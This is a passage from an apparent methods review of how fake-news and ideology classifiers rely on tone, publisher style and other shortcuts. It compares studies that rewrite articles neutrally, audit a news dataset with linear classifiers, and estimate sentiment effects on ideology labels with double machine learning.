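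Averages can also hide changes to individual answers. After neutral rewriting, Llama still labelled 20 per cent of the real GossipCop articles as fake, but its answer changed for 159 of the 792, to "fake" for 81 and to "real" for 78. Some of these changes may come from details of the rewriting other than tone.

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are biased towards calling neutral news real and emotional news fake. But the analysis behind this conclusion covers only Llama, which had not learned from any labelled fake news in the study. Their results for SheepDog on neutral articles show the opposite pattern. On PolitiFact, SheepDog called 31 per cent of the neutral versions of real articles fake, compared with 9 per cent of the originals. On GossipCop, it called 93 per cent of the neutral versions fake, and its macro-F1 fell to 39.6, far below its score when the researchers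 reversed the usual sentiments.

This may be because real celebrity news is rarely neutral, so a detector trained on it might learn to associate a flat tone with fakes. SheepDog may also respond to traces of the rewriting. Either way, the link between tone and answer varies by detector.

### Training on neutral text

Like Wan and colleagues, Tahmasebi and colleagues propose making every article neutral before training and again before use. For their version, AdSent, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the neutral training articles, using cross-entropy on the probabilities of the words "fake" and "real". The detector scored 87.8 on neutral PolitiFact articles and 78.3 on neutral GossipCop articles, close to SheepDog's scores on the originals. On PolitiFact articles rewritten in the style of particular newspapers and magazines, it scored 84 to 88, while SheepDog scored 80 to 82.

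The method depends on the rewriting model removing tone consistently. To check this, the researchers rewrote the positive, negative and neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles again, all in a neutral tone, and gave them to the untrained Llama. Its scores stayed within two points of its score on the first neutral versions, so an article's starting tone made little difference.

AdSent's success may come more from its larger model than from training on neutral text. It uses Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights, while SheepDog is based on RoBERTa, which has about 125 million in its standard version. A Llama detector fine-tuned on the original articles would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the larger model, but the study doesn't include one.

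A high score on neutral text does not mean that a detector can tell whether an article is true. Rewriting an article in a neutral tone keeps its topic and much of its wording, and either may reveal its source.

### Auditing a dataset with simple classifiers

Verma measured how well a classifier can perform using such cues on the widely used "Fake and Real News" collection. It contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published detectors routinely score above 98 per cent on it.

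Verma used simple linear classifiers and kept them the same while changing the data. They represent an article by the words and pairs of neighbouring words it contains. Each of these gets the value

(1 + ln n) × (1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + d)))

where n is how often the word or pair occurs in the article, N is the number of training articles and d is the number of those that contain it. The values are therefore highest for words that are common in the article but rare elsewhere. After scaling these values to remove the effect of article length, the classifier takes a weighted sum of them. Verma could therefore see which words counted as evidence, delete them and train again. The table shows F1 for fake articles.

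| Information available to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject label only, no text | 100.0 |
| Full text | 99.4 |
| Without duplicate articles | 98.7 |
| Without the Reuters name | 98.9 |
| Without either | 98.1 |
| Also without the 100 words with the largest weights | 96.0 |
| Also without the 1,000 words with the largest weights | 92.6 |

The subject label gives a perfect score because the real articles have only two subjects, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others. The agency's name appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fakes. In a random split, 19.4 per cent of the test articles also occur word for word in the training set, so a classifier could have memorised them.

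Removing the duplicates and the Reuters name lowered F1 by only 1.2 points, because the two groups of publishers also write differently. The strongest remaining signs of real news included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in agency reports. Signs of fake news included "video", "watch" and "getty", which comes from picture credits. A classifier trained on only 543 articles learned enough of this difference to reach an F1 of 93.3.

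Like Sharma, Verma retrained the classifier after every deletion, so the table doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on a cue. Removing the Reuters name lowers the score by only half a point because many other words can take its place, but the original classifier may still have relied on it heavily. One could check by deleting the name from the test articles and leaving the classifier unchanged, the approach Tahmasebi and colleagues took with tone.

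### Tests on other subjects and other data

Verma also tested the classifiers on articles whose subject labels did not appear in training. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 99.1 to 80.7, largely because only 12 per cent of the articles in the new test set were fake, compared with 46 per cent in the usual one. The classifier found 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 5.5 per cent of the real articles. When fakes are rare, those false alarms make up a larger share of what it flags, so precision is 70 per cent. With the usual proportion of fakes, the same error rates would give 94 per cent. When Verma matched the proportions, F1 was 94.3, so about five of the 18 points lost reflect a real decline.

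DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did better than the linear classifier on the usual test set, with an F1 of 99.9, but much worse on the new subjects. It classified almost everything as fake and scored 25.9, or 68.9 with matched proportions. It scored 99.95 on validation articles, which had the same subjects as the training set, so a developer would have had no warning of the drop. Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar results. Verma concludes that the more powerful network learned the differences between publishers more precisely instead of learning to judge truth. The test can't separate publisher from topic, because the subject labels reflect both.

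Testing on later articles, by contrast, barely affected either classifier once Verma had matched the proportions. Publishers' styles changed little over the period, so a detector could keep relying on them. Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested on the most recent articles, but Verma's result suggests that this doesn't rule out reliance on publisher style.

Finally, Verma trained the classifiers on the whole collection and tested them on LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 short political statements. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as always answering "real", which is right 56 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that they had not learned a general way to recognise false claims. It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the change of source, because LIAR statements are also much shorter, averaging 18 words against about 415 for the original articles.

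An audit like this helps researchers interpret a sentiment score. If Reuters writes in a more restrained tone than the flagged outlets, a detector could improve on a sentiment test by learning Reuters' style. Verma didn't measure sentiment, but the audit shows that researchers would have to rule out publisher style as an explanation for such a score in any detector trained on this collection. They could do so using articles from publishers that have issued both accurate and false reports, so that style no longer predicts the label.

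### Ideology labels before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare a model's labels with people's. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) does this with articles from AllSides, a site that labels news as left, centre or right. It compares labels from human experts, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 2,000 labelled articles, and Llama 3.3. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from about 50 to 72.5. Since the training labels were about ideology, the study can show whether training also changed how closely the model's answers follow sentiment.

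Llama 3.3 first scored the sentiment of each article towards the people, organisations and ideas it mentions, from −1 to +1. The study then combined these scores by topic, such as "Donald Trump" or "Healthcare". A simple comparison of sentiment with ideology would be misleading, because some topics are more common in left-leaning or right-leaning articles. The study therefore uses double machine learning, which has three steps:

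1. Predict the ideology label Y from the topics an article covers.
2. Predict the sentiment F towards a topic from the same information.
3. Measure how the remaining variation in ideology depends on the remaining variation in sentiment.

In its simplest form, the last step fits

Y − Ŷ = θ(F − F̂) + error

where Ŷ and F̂ are the predictions and θ is the estimated effect of sentiment. The study estimates the effects of all topics together. On its scale, a step from left to centre or from centre to right counts as 1, and positive effects point to the right.

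Two versions of the study reach different conclusions about fine-tuning. The later one uses 9,830 articles and finds significant effects for all four sources of labels on six topics. The table shows how much the average label shifts when sentiment towards a topic rises by one standard deviation.

| Topic | Humans | GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.106 |
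| Republican Party | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

GPT-4o-mini's labels follow sentiment more closely than the human labels do on all six topics, and fine-tuning brings them closer to the human level. The confidence intervals for GPT-4o-mini and the humans overlap on every topic except Trump, so the evidence that GPT-4o-mini exaggerates the role of sentiment comes mainly from that topic.

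A second analysis covers only the articles about Trump and compares relatively negative ones (at the 25th percentile of sentiment) with relatively positive ones (at the 75th). The estimated effect is 0.255 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.158 after fine-tuning and 0.135 for the humans, though the human estimate falls just short of statistical significance. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate and its answers less dependent on sentiment towards Trump.

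### How the conclusion changed

The earlier version, which Chatterjee presented at a workshop in July 2026, reports almost the opposite. According to its abstract, only the fine-tuned model showed significant effects for groups of related topics, while the human labels showed none. The abstract attributes this to shortcut learning, in which fine-tuning taught the model a misleading link between sentiment and ideology.

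That version analysed only 1,265 articles, and its own estimates don't clearly support this conclusion. For foreign affairs and climate, the effect was −0.014 with human labels and −0.013 with the fine-tuned model's labels. Only the second was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. For social issues, the estimates had opposite signs, but only 22 articles covered that group of topics. The abstract also omits a significant effect of −0.015 for GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning, on articles about elections.

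Chatterjee had warned in the workshop paper that its sample might be too small to detect effects in the human labels. The later version has nearly eight times as many articles, and significant effects do appear in the human labels, so the main contrast behind the shortcut interpretation disappears. The number of articles about Trump rose from 233 to 1,424, enough to detect effects that had not been significant for any source of labels. The later version also groups the topics differently and gives more weight to individual topics, so the change isn't due only to sample size.

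The later version identifies one possible shortcut, but in the models without fine-tuning. Among articles about elections and campaigns, sentiment has a significant effect for GPT-4o-mini (0.034) and Llama (0.056), but not for the humans (0.016) or the fine-tuned model (0.009). Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link with sentiment here too.

The F1 scores are the same in both versions, 72.48 for the fine-tuned model and 54.61 for Llama, although the collection was much larger in the second. The scores therefore probably come from a smaller set of articles than the new estimates of sentiment effects.

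### Limits of the estimated effects

Llama 3.3 produced the sentiment scores, which no human checked, and was also one of the models compared. If it misreads a sarcastic article as praise for Trump, it may also label the article as right-leaning for that reason. These matching errors would inflate the estimated effect for Llama, which is the largest on five of the six topics. The study ran the sentiment analysis and the ideology labelling in separate sessions, but that doesn't prevent the problem. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o-mini is less exposed to it, though errors in Llama's scores could still distort both estimates.

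The study also doesn't account for which outlet published an article. An outlet that praises Trump probably also chooses different stories and words from other outlets. A model that responded only to those words would still appear to respond to sentiment. Controlling for the outlet would be difficult, because outlet and ideology are so closely related that little variation would remain.

The similarity between the fine-tuned model and the humans is partly expected. If fine-tuning had made all the model's labels identical to the human ones, the estimated effects would also have been identical, however the model produced its labels. The estimates therefore show that the model's labels follow sentiment about as closely as people's do, but not that the model reaches them in the same way.

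### Evidence of use from inputs and outputs

Of these methods, editing comes closest to showing that a classifier uses an attribute, because the classifier is tested on the same article with and without it. Any change in the output must come from something in the edit. If the edit was meant to change the tone, researchers still have to show that the tone caused the difference, and not a distorted quotation or a phrase typical of the rewriting model. Editing is also easier for some attributes than others. A language model can make an article more cheerful in seconds, but changing its publisher's style without affecting anything else is much harder.

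An audit can reveal cues that few people would think to test, such as whether a text mentions a weekday when the task is detecting fake news. It can't show which cues a particular network uses, and an audit with simple classifiers can miss cues that depend on the meaning of a whole sentence, such as irony. Chatterjee's method works on unedited articles and needs no access to the model's weights, but it can't separate sentiment from correlated features that the analysis leaves out.

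Editing would also improve the before-and-after test of sentiment. Researchers could give a detector positive, negative and neutral versions of the same articles before and after training, and record both the overall score and the number of individual answers that change. Because the versions share a topic and most of their facts, the result could not be explained by differences between film reviews, such as the kinds of film they discuss. The test would still need a control detector trained on news in which tone had no link to the label.
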